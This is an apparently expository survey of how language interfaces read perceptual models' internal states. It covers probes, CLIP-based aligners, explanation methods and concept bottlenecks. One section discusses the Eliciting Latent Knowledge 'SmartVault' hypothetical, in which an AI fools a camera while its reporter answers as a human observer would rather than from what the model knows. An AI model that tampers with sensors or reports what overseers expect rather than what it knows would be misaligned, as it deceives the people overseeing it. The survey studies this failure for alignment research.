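# Attaching language interfaces to perceptual models: how they work and whose knowledge they report

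## The task: getting a perceptual model's knowledge into words

A perceptual model is a neural network that learns from images, video or sensor readings instead of text. Some classify what a camera shows, some fill in missing parts of a picture, and some, often called world models, forecast how a scene will develop. Many don't output words, so engineers add a language interface to get them. A language interface is any component that turns the model's internal numbers into sentences or scores for sentences. The sentences usually read well, but it is much harder to establish whether they report what the model represents or only what a person looking at the same footage would have said.

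V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a convenient example because its training used no text. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on a million still images and more than a million hours of internet video. The procedure cuts a clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. An encoder network turns each visible block into a vector (a list of numbers). A smaller second network takes these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' vectors. The correct vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip, and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and target. The model never predicts pixels, which Assran and colleagues see as an advantage because a video contains unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, as well as predictable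 ones, such as the path of a moving object.

The predictor is the trained network whose knowledge someone wants to put into words. It takes an input x and computes a set of numbers z = f(x), called its latent state. For a single frame of 256 by 256 pixels, the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder computes a grid of 16 by 16 vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers. That is more than the frame itself contains, which is fewer than 200,000 colour values.

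Nobody can read z directly, because its numbers have no labels and training doesn't push each number to stand for a single thing. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) searched video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, for the direction in which a ball moves across the screen, using synthetic clips for which they knew the answer. They found that the encoders represent direction across roughly 40 to 50 independent dimensions. When they tried to change the direction by pushing the state along one of those dimensions, they missed the intended angle by more than 80 degrees, but pushing along all of them together brought the error under half a degree.

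Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the problem by printing a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump, the raw contents of a file as rows of digits and letters. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person standing in the savannah. They also make the point formally with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Because the predictor computes z from x alone, the theorem implies that z cannot hold more information about the scene than x does. But the predictor may arrange the information so that a simple calculation on z can pick out a fact that someone could, in principle, work out from the pixels only with enormous labour. This modest sense of "knowledge" is the one that matters for a language interface.

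### Reading one fact at a time

Most of the methods work with embeddings. An embedding is a vector that stands for an input, or for a piece of one, so that similar inputs ought to have similar vectors. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), a study of driving footage, makes one by averaging all the vectors that a smaller V-JEPA 2 encoder computes for a clip, which leaves 1,024 numbers. The encoder in that study is frozen: its weights stay fixed while another component trains on its output. To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers commonly use cosine similarity,

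cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Similarity only ranks inputs against each other. To find out whether z contains a particular fact, the standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced. It is a small classifier with one line of mathematics in it:

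p = softmax(Wz + b).

W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no question about a 1,024-number embedding, the probe learns 2,050 numbers from examples with known answers. Training the probe does not change the predictor. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once.

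Joseph and colleagues used such probes to separate physically possible clips from impossible ones, in which, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. The clips came in matched pairs that differed only at a single breakpoint frame. On the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than chance. Their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, then fell again towards the output. So the model represents something about whether a scene obeys physics, although its training included no labels of this kind, and probes recover that information better from intermediate layers than from the last one.

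It is easy to read too much into a probe's score, whether high or low. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small digit-recognition network before it had any training, and the error fell from 8 to 2 percent because of the random weights alone. A high score can therefore owe more to the input than to anything the predictor learned. A low score may only mean that the probe was too weak. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested three probes on the same frozen predictor, V-JEPA 2. They used pairs of near-identical videos with opposite answers, and counted a pair only if both answers were right. A linear probe on the averaged features got 47.9 percent of the pairs, and a small neural network on the same averaged features got 86.3 percent. An attentive probe, which works on the whole sequence of vectors and learns how to weigh them,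 got 94.4 percent. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the original V-JEPA paper, had also used an attentive probe in its evaluations.

Results also differ from fact to fact. In *RigidBench* (2026), linear probes on the video generator Wan recovered objects' positions well at every depth, but their orientation and velocity only weakly. Whether the model knows what is happening in a clip is therefore too coarse a question for a probe. Punzo and colleagues also point out that a successful probe shows that someone can decode a fact, not that the model uses it.

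A probe can also only be used to answer the question its builder fixed in advance, whereas people mostly want to ask any question they like and get a sentence back. Punzo and colleagues could have allowed this, since their benchmark of video pairs was originally a question-answering test, but they converted the questions to a yes-or-no judgement. Attaching a language model would have required more training on images and text, and the score would then no longer have measured only what the frozen features held. Anyone who builds a language interface has to accept this extra training and then find out what it did.

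### The vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains what can go wrong using an imagined building called the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond, a camera, and so many actuators that no person can operate them well, so an AI system runs it. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

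Some action sequences, such as closing a door on a robber, are simple enough to follow. Others are far too complicated, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, while the predicted footage would still look perfect. If the predictor forecasts that footage correctly, and does so because the action sequence interferes with the camera, then its latent state must represent the interference somewhere. The diamond's owner would like to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer drawn from that latent state. Christiano and colleagues call the component that would supply the answer a reporter. It is a language interface in the sense used above, a function R(z, q) that takes a latent state z and a question q and returns an answer.

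Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a system that searches for good-looking footage might find a way around the new cameras too.

They then describe two interfaces that someone might end up with after training. The direct translator works out the state of the world that z represents, w(z), and answers the question about that:

R(z, q) = the answer to q in w(z).

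The human simulator uses z for something else. It recovers the observation o, which in the vault means the footage and the list of actions, and returns the answer h(o, q) that a person would give after looking at it:

R(z, q) = h(o(z), q).

Both of them read the latent state, so showing that an interface depends on z does not establish which one it is. Recovering o is not very hard in the vault, since the predictor already turns z into footage. V-JEPA 2 has no such output, but Alain and Bengio mention earlier work that reconstructed input images from a network's features, with some details lost.

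Christiano and colleagues illustrate the direct translator and the human simulator with an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor represents the individual cells. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large square, and they infer objects from patterns in these counts. One such object has a size of five and drifts diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that this object is at a given place at a given time. The direct translator looks up which cell pattern the word for the object refers to, then adds up the probability of all the histories in which that pattern is at that place. The human simulator discards the cells, keeps the counts, and reasons from them as a person would. Both are short programs with the same inputs and the same kind of output.

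Now suppose that someone trains an interface on n examples, where the correct answer yᵢ comes from a person who studied the observation, so that yᵢ = h(oᵢ, qᵢ). The loss is

L(R) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(R(zᵢ, qᵢ), yᵢ),

with ℓ equal to zero when the two answers agree. The human simulator returns h(oᵢ, qᵢ), which is yᵢ by definition, so its loss is zero whatever the people say. The direct translator returns the fact that zᵢ represents. Its loss is zero as well, provided that the predictor represents the training cases correctly and the people are right about them. A careful designer will try to make sure of exactly that, by training only on cases which people can judge with confidence. In the vault, that could mean letting a weak AI run the actuators, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious. The result is a tie at zero.

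| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer: diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place (training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber takes it in plain view (training) | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Robber takes it and fakes the camera feed (later use) | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two interfaces differ only in the last row. The training set cannot include that case with a correct label, because the labelers get it wrong.

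Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator copies the error and keeps its loss at zero, while the direct translator answers correctly and incurs a loss. Christiano and colleagues roughly estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach direct translation, the training can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Few datasets of captions or answers are that accurate. Christiano and colleagues see promising ways to handle such errors, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They consider it a deeper problem that the two models do equally well when the labels are perfect.

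The argument shows that the two interfaces have the same loss, but not that training will produce the human simulator. Factors other than the loss may favour either one. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later post by the Alignment Research Center on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), concedes that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues also count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and the model has the information to do better. The fake diamond example meets all three conditions, but many disputed captions would not.

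Telling the two interfaces apart in practice, on cases where a human observer would be wrong, is a large subject of its own, and so is the possibility that w(z) has no neat counterpart in human terms. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the vault paper, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The mapping is easy if the predictor records what is at each point in space, because the interface can then go through the points, find the diamond, and check whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. Other facts may not be as easy to map.

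### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for an image classifier's decision. An introspective explanation describes how the system reached its output, for example that a bird is a Western Grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation". A justifying explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a Western Grebe "because it has red eyes". They built the justifying kind because they thought people who don't specialize in computer vision would find it more useful.

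Their choice is reasonable, but it means the system's sentences may not reflect how the classifier made its decision. The system takes image features and the predicted species from a bird classifier and generates a sentence word by word. Training rewards a sentence for resembling what people wrote about the picture and for letting a separate text classifier guess the species from the words alone. Neither reward depends on what led the image classifier to its decision. If the image classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the system could still write about red eyes and earn the same reward.

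The species name can also supply words by itself. Hendricks and colleagues explain that if a captioning network mistakes a red eye for a red eyebrow, the species name can correct the mistake, because red eyes are more likely for some species than for others. This makes the sentences more accurate, but it also means that "red eye" can appear in a sentence because of the species alone. For comparison, they trained a version that received only the species name. It produced one fixed sentence per species, which a reader could easily take for a description of the photograph.

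A follow-up, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), added highlighting of image regions. Its system answers a question about an image, writes a justification modelled on human explanations, and produces two highlight maps, one for the answer and one for the justification. Separate maps make sense because the part of the image that drove the answer may not be the part the justification describes.

The distinction between introspection and justification does not exactly match the one between direct translator and human simulator. A direct translator describes the diamond rather than the filters, so it gives no introspective explanation. But its statements must be based on what the predictor represents. A justification doesn't have to be, so a human simulator could justify any number of decisions in ways that satisfy everyone.

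### Four places a sentence can come from

Suppose an interface attached to the vault's predictor outputs "The diamond is on the pedestal." The sentence may come from the predictor's state. In that case, z represents a diamond at that spot and would represent its absence if someone had taken it. The interface's builder usually hopes for this source.

The interface may also roughly reconstruct the input from the state z and describe it as an onlooker would. While the camera works, nobody will notice that the sentence describes the input rather than reporting what the model knows. If the feed is faked, the sentence will be false even though z contains the information needed to correct it.

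Another source is the habits of the people who write the descriptions. People who caption vault footage will mention the diamond nearly every time and the camera's wiring almost never, whatever state the wiring is in. An interface trained on their captions learns from them what to mention, so it may never report a fact that is present in z and easy to decode. The bird sentences show similar omissions on a small scale. The people who wrote them were describing birds for a different purpose and often left out the features that identify the species. When Hendricks and colleagues trained a text classifier to name the species from such sentences, it succeeded on 22 percent of new ones.

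Finally, the words may come from the language model's prior knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text can make a reasonable guess about where diamonds in vaults are kept, and can complete the sentence without using the predictor. The bird descriptions written from the species name alone are a simple example.

Real sentences probably mix these sources, even within a few words, and a correct sentence can come from any of them. There are three kinds of interface. The first maps the predictor's features into a vector space shared with text, so that a caption can be scored against an image. The second routes the predictor's decision through a layer of named concepts. The third passes the features to a language model, which writes the sentences.

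## Mapping the model's features into a shared image-text space

An interface needs comparable vectors for a picture and a caption to score how well they match. The usual way to get them is contrastive alignment, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and most of the methods below depend on it.

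Each training step takes K captioned pictures. The encoders turn them into K image vectors and K text vectors, and the program computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every caption j, usually as a cosine. Dividing by a small number τ, the temperature, stretches the differences. A softmax across the captions then gives, for each picture, the probability that each caption belongs to it, and a softmax across the pictures does the same for each caption. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give a loss equivalent to

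L = −(1/2K) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

In other words, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right partner, averaged over all pictures and captions. Suppose that K is 3 and the cosines are as follows:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Cat photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
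| Bus photo | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With τ = 0.1, the dog photo's row becomes 3, 2, 0. The softmax gives the right caption a probability of e³/(e³ + e² + e⁰), or about 0.71, which contributes 0.35 to the loss. The other two rows contribute 0.17 and 0.41, and the three columns contribute 0.17, 0.41 and 0.24. The loss is the average of these six numbers, 0.29. Encoders that could not tell the pictures apart would have a loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

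Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss. If it pushed the dog photo and the cat caption apart, from 0.20 to 0.00, the loss would fall to 0.21. To do that, the image encoder has to represent something that separates dogs from cats. Representing the colour of the sofa doesn't lower the loss unless some captions mention the colour or something that goes with it.

CLIP's image encoder has therefore learned from captions which features of a picture to keep. Putting its features into words is a different and easier task than doing the same for V-JEPA 2. When CLIP places a photo near "a dog on grass", it does what it was trained to do, and this is not evidence that a model trained without captions represents dogs. Such a model has no text encoder, and its vectors may have a different number of dimensions from CLIP's.

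### Borrowing CLIP's text encoder

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect the two with a single linear layer. They freeze both models and run photos from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes, through each. Every photo yields a pair of vectors, zᵢ from the predictor and eᵢ from CLIP's image encoder. They then fit an aligner, a map with a table of weights W and an offset b, by least squares:

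minimise over W and b: (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Wzᵢ + b − eᵢ‖².

The aligner maps the model's features z to Wz + b in CLIP's shared image-text space. Fitting it uses no captions, and about a fifth of the ImageNet photos was enough. The method scores a phrase such as "red food" by inserting it into templates like "a photo of the large {}", averaging the vectors that CLIP's text encoder computes, and taking the cosine between this average and Wz + b. A new phrase needs no further training.

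Moayeri and colleagues restricted the aligner to affine maps because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. This restriction is sensible because a deep network in that position could compute information that was only implicit in the predictor's features, and a reader would then credit the predictor with computing it.

Moayeri and colleagues tested CLIP and encoders trained only on ImageNet, some with its class labels and some without. None of the ImageNet encoders was trained on captions. The team measured alignment in two ways. The first was R², the share of the variation in the target model's features that the aligner predicts on new photos. It exceeded 0.6 for many pairs of models. The second, which they call retained accuracy, is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on features mapped from another model, divided by the target model's own accuracy. Many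 encoders aligned well to CLIP. Mapping from CLIP to the other models retained less accuracy, which the team attributes mainly to CLIP's space having fewer dimensions.

The scores were then used for zero-shot classification, which predicts the class whose name has the highest cosine similarity to the image, without labelled examples of the classes. On a task with 17 coarse classes, the vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. The aligner had to rely on distinctions already in the features, so this is good evidence that the encoders had learned such categories without being given their names.

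On handwritten digits and house numbers, most of the encoders did barely better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since ImageNet hardly requires it. But the aligner was also trained only on ImageNet, so it may not have learned how the encoders represent digits. A linear probe trained on digits would help distinguish between these explanations.

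Most of the encoders named colours better than CLIP did, but this result also calls for caution. The test used eleven plain patches, one for each colour, so one extra correct answer raised accuracy by nine percentage points. In a larger test on RIVAL10, a set of photos with 28 labelled attributes, the colour phrases seemed to be the least reliable and the phrases for body parts and other components the most reliable. The average AUROC was 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random photo with the attribute scores higher than a random photo without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Moayeri and colleagues also fed these scores into a simple classifier, which makes a concept bottleneck model, a type covered in the next section.

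A different aligner, trained to pick the right ImageNet class name instead of reproducing CLIP's features, did about 5 percentage points better on tasks resembling ImageNet and 11 points worse on unrelated ones. Its training only required it to preserve information that helps pick the class name. The least-squares aligner has a broader target, CLIP's features, but its training doesn't require it to preserve anything outside that target either.

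### What a good fit leaves out

Imagine that the vault's predictor has just two features. Feature a measures how strongly the diamond looks present, and feature t measures how strongly the predictor registers tampering with the camera. Suppose that CLIP has one relevant feature, e, and that e = a. Least squares looks for the weights that minimise the average of

(w_a·a + w_t·t + b − a)².

The weights (1, 0) with b = 0 bring this to zero, and if a and t vary independently in the training clips, no other choice does. R² is then 1. But the aligned feature no longer contains t, so it is the same for a real diamond and a faked picture of one. Rephrasing the question as "a tampered camera" or "a false image" will not help, because every phrase is compared with the same aligned feature.

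If the training clips contain no tampering, t never changes, so the data do not determine its weight. The weight then depends on how the fit was initialized and on any penalty for large weights. Moayeri and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

CLIP may pick up a faint trace of tampering, so that e = a + 0.05t. Least squares then gives the weights (1, 0.05). A two-unit change in t moves the result by 0.1, while the same change in a moves it by 2. The information survives in principle, but ordinary variation in how the diamond looks would easily hide it. If a and t are independent and have equal variance, an aligner that ignored t completely would still have an R² of 1/1.0025, or about 0.998.

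The toy model may even overstate what CLIP can detect. CLIP computes its features from the picture, which shows a diamond if the fake is perfect. The vault's predictor could infer the tampering from the list of actions it also receives, but CLIP doesn't get that list. CLIP's features therefore play the same role in training the aligner as the human answers did in the vault, because in both cases the best fit reproduces another observer's interpretation of the same footage.

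A good fit on new photos shows that a linear map can recover much of CLIP's embedding of a picture from the features of a predictor that was never trained on text. A comparison with an untrained network would strengthen this finding, given Alain and Bengio's results with random weights. The fit doesn't show that CLIP's embedding covers everything the predictor represents, because R² measures how much of the variation in CLIP's embeddings the map recovers, not how much of the predictor's own state text can describe. As with a probe, a good fit also doesn't show that the predictor uses the information.

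### What captions make an image encoder keep

Whether CLIP's feature is more like a or like a + 0.05t depends on its training. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove a theorem about this. They imagine that hidden factors generate each picture x₁ and its text x₂:

x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂).

The content c is identical in both. The style s may change between picture and text, so the text gets an altered version s̃. The factors m₁ occur only in pictures, for example background noise, and m₂ only in texts. In place of the loss for a finite batch, Daunhawer and colleagues analyse the form that it approaches as the number of mismatched pairs grows without limit:

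L = E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½[H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))],

where g₁ and g₂ are the encoders, E is the average over matching pairs, and H is entropy, which is higher when the vectors spread out more.

The theorem assumes that f₁ and f₂ are smooth and have smooth inverses, that the factors are continuous with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, and that every style factor has some chance of changing. It also requires the encoders to have exactly as many outputs as there are content factors. Under these conditions, any smooth encoders that minimise L satisfy g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. They recover all the content and nothing else, although h may mix the individual content factors. Intuitively, this is because minimising L makes the encoders' outputs match and spreads the vectors out. If the image encoder's output depended on m₁, the text encoder could not match it,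 and if the output left out some of the content, the vectors could be spread out more.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on computer-rendered scenes with written descriptions. The texts always gave the object's shape and rough position. The trained image encoder retained both and mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which the texts never mentioned. This held however many outputs the encoder had. When the encoder had spare capacity, it also retained the object's colour, which the texts gave only approximately. The division between retained and discarded information is therefore less exact than in the theorem when the theorem's assumptions fail.

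Real captions also omit or misstate things that a person could have described. Cai and colleagues extend the analysis to omissions, which they call selection bias, and to errors, which they call perturbation bias. In one of their examples, the picture shows a large black cat, and the caption gets the shape right but calls the cat red and omits its size. They prove that encoders that minimise the same idealised loss depend only on the factors that captions mention and leave undistorted, and that adding more captions of the same kind does not change this.

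Their guarantee is only that the map from the retained factors to the features is locally invertible, so two very different scenes could still share a representation. Cai and colleagues also point out that the idealised loss and the loss engineers use may not have the same minimum.

A factor that captions omit can still be predicted from the learned features if it tends to occur with one that captions mention. In simulations with ten factors, Cai and colleagues could hardly predict the omitted factors when all ten were independent, but could partly predict some of them when the factors were correlated. An interface might therefore seem to report tampering if the diamond is missing from every test clip with tampering, but it would fail when a thief replaced the diamond with a convincing picture of it.

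Cai and colleagues also found that two OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP, recognised animals and objects better than emotions and judgements of character, which captions rarely mention. Emotions may also be harder to see, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the captions. Omissions can also help, as in their simulations, where a classifier did better under changed conditions when the text had left out the factors that changed.

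Even a fact that CLIP's image encoder does keep may be out of reach for a phrase. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examines whether encoders of this type can tell left from right. On one of them, ConvNeXt-CLIP, a probe scored 0.937, while real captions scored 0.481, no better than a coin toss. The study models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = Φ( δᵀΔμ / (2√(δᵀΣδ)) ).

Δμ is the difference between the average image vectors of the two arrangements, Σ describes the scatter around those averages, δ is the direction along which the captions score an image, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If δ is perpendicular to Δμ, the answer is no better than chance, however far apart the two averages are.

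*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds a similar problem with attributes, such as which of two objects is red. The image and text vectors both contain this information, but the cosine similarity between them doesn't reflect it. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors recovers much of it. Text-to-concept compares features with the same text vectors, so a low score for a phrase is weak evidence that the predictor doesn't represent what the phrase describes.

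### Turning vectors back into words

Text-to-concept can only check phrases that someone has thought of. Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, concept-to-text, which starts from a vector in the predictor's space and produces a word for it. They map the vector into CLIP's space with the same aligner and pass it to ZeroCap, a system that uses a CLIP vector to steer the language model GPT-2 as it generates text. Neither CLIP nor GPT-2 needs further training.

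The test used vectors from the final layer of three ImageNet classifiers. Each class has one vector, which the classifier multiplies by a photo's features to score the photo for that class. The researchers rescaled the vectors to resemble ordinary features and limited GPT-2's output to one word to reduce made-up content. Paid workers then saw the word next to a collage of photos from the class.

Moayeri and colleagues report success in over 92 percent of cases for each classifier, counting every answer except "unrelated to the images", including those where the word named some other object in the photos. Averaged over the three classifiers, the workers judged that the word described the main object in 67 percent of cases. The words were correct for the classes "lion" and "monastery" with all three classifiers, but for "front curtain" they were "small", "Pluto" and "world".

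Decoding a classification vector is a more interesting test than captioning a photo, because the vector has no picture behind it for the decoder to describe. But the workers checked the decoded words against photos of the class, not against the classifier's behaviour. The decoder turned one classifier's "water tower" vector into "freeway", which Moayeri and colleagues read as a spurious feature of the class. If they are right, the classifier may be using roads to recognise water towers, but the aligner or GPT-2 could also have supplied the association. One way to find out would be to add roads to photos and see whether the classifier's "water tower" score changes.

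### Describing what drove a decision

Text-to-concept has another weakness when used to explain a single prediction, because it describes the whole picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a photo that a classifier labels "cat" and for which text-to-concept offers "cushions". The photo does contain cushions, but they are a poor explanation of why the classifier chose "cat". The paper's method, TEXTER, is meant to isolate the features behind the decision before describing them.

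TEXTER first estimates how much each of the classifier's neurons contributed to the predicted class's score. It uses integrated gradients, which raises the features step by step from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the score responds to each neuron along the way. TEXTER keeps the top six neurons and generates an artificial picture, the concept image, that activates them as strongly as possible. It then runs this image through the classifier and an aligner like the one in text-to-concept, and compares the result with about 130 candidate phrases. The three closest phrases make up the explanation. For the cat, TEXTER gives "whisker spots".

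Single neurons in transformers tend to mix several features, so for these models TEXTER first applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the features as a longer list in which most entries are zero. When Yamauchi and colleagues ran the concept images back through a vision transformer, it assigned the original class to 11 percent of them without the autoencoder and to 99 percent with it.

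That test supports the concept images but provides little evidence about the phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues judged each method's phrases mainly by how well they matched TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER scored highest on all five classifiers. This comparison favours TEXTER because TEXTER picks its phrases to fit those images. When the researchers compared the phrases with the original photos, text-to-concept scored highest on all five. They acknowledge that these measures do not directly show whether a phrase reflects the evidence the classifier used.

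A further test comes closer to measuring whether the classifier relies on what the phrases name. For each phrase, a segmentation model marks the part of the photo that the phrase refers to. Yamauchi and colleagues then gradually reveal the marked regions on a blank image and track the classifier's score for the class. If the classifier relies on what the phrase names, the score should rise early. The table gives the area under the score curve, where higher is better, and includes phrases drawn at random from the candidates for comparison.

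| Classifier | Random phrases | Text-to-concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

TEXTER performs best in every case, and also when the marked regions are deleted instead of revealed. The margins over random phrases are small, between 0.008 and 0.042, and text-to-concept does no better than random phrases on two of the five classifiers. The test also assumes that evidence has a definite location in the photo. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" cover much the same pixels, so the test can hardly distinguish an explanation by shape from one by texture.

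The candidate phrases also limit TEXTER. A language model given only the name of the predicted class writes 100 of them, and a vision-language model given both the photo and the class name writes the other 30. TEXTER can therefore explain a prediction only with phrases that one of these models generated as plausible for that class. If the classifier recognises cats by a watermark in the corner of the photo and neither model generates "watermark", TEXTER will still choose the best of the available phrases, and the resulting explanation may look sensible.

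Later methods keep the aligner but select phrases by their effect on the prediction. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) introduces FaithTrace, which derives a direction from each phrase and ranks the phrases by how quickly the class score changes along their directions. A phrase that describes the photo well but doesn't affect the class score should then rank low.

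Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove concepts from a classifier's features and check whether its prediction changes. They fit one map from the classifier's features to CLIP's space and another back. They also subtract the average from CLIP's image vectors and from the concept vectors, because the two occupy separate regions of the shared space. Then they search for the smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, and for the smallest set whose removal changes it. For some photos that a classifier labelled "ship", the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label.

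Erasing a concept gives much better evidence about a decision than a high cosine similarity does, because it shows what the classifier does without that concept. But the test assumes that the erasure leaves other concepts unchanged. Canizales and colleagues note that, in practice, erasing one concept may also change the strength of others, so some of the apparent importance of "harbour" may come from water or boats.

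## Routing decisions through named concepts

A phrase can fit an image's features well yet describe nothing that affected the classifier's decision. TEXTER and the erasure experiments look for this connection after training. A concept bottleneck model has the connection built in, because it first predicts how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present, then predicts the label from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues gave the design its current form in 2020, although similar classifiers date back to 2009.

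The model consists of two maps,

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

The concept encoder g turns an input x into k scores, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into a label. In many models f is a single layer of weights, which show how much each concept adds to a label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that typed decision models have the same structure. In these models, a language model answers a fixed list of questions about an input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

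Suppose that a model recognises Western Grebes from three concepts, and that its label predictor has learned the formula

P(grebe) = σ(4 · red eye + 2 · white throat + 1 · pointed bill − 4),

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a photo taken in poor light, the concept scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The sum is 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.35, so the label is "not a grebe". A birdwatcher notices that the eye is in fact red and changes the first score to 1. The sum rises to 2.6, the probability to 0.93, and the label changes to "grebe".

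Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It shows that the label depends on the score named "red eye", but not that the score measures only red eyes. Most of the research below is about whether scores measure only the concepts they are named after.

### Training the two maps

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes the three training methods that Koh and colleagues introduced. Here, c is the true concept values, y is the true label, L_c is the loss on the concepts, and L_y is the loss on the label.

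| Training | Concept encoder g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum |

In independent training, f is trained only on true concept values, usually zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to exploit peculiarities of the encoder's scores. In sequential training, f is trained on the scores themselves and can use any information they contain. Joint training allows more of this, because the label loss also changes the encoder. The number λ sets the weight of the concept loss. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in training ties the concept names to the numbers they label.

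### A new model or an existing predictor

The concepts in a bottleneck model trained from scratch explain only that model's decisions. They reveal little about what V-JEPA 2 represents about a clip, because the new model has its own encoder and its own knowledge. Fine-tuning V-JEPA 2 with a concept loss causes a milder version of this problem, because the loss may teach the encoder a concept it didn't represent before.

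To learn about an existing predictor, an engineer has to freeze it and compute the concept scores from its latent state z. Each score then works like a named probe, as in the classifier that Moayeri and colleagues placed on their text-to-concept scores. Such a bottleneck can show which concepts are decodable from z, but it doesn't automatically explain the existing predictor's decisions, because the label predictor on top is new. To explain those decisions, the engineer would have to train the label predictor on the existing predictor's outputs instead of the true labels and check that the two agree on new inputs, though even then they might agree for different reasons.

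It also matters which model supplies the scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs, language-in-a-bottle and post-hoc concept bottleneck models, that apply the label layer directly to CLIP's similarity scores between a picture and the concept phrases. Both build on an existing model, CLIP, so the scores show what CLIP's encoders compute.

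### Where the concept labels come from

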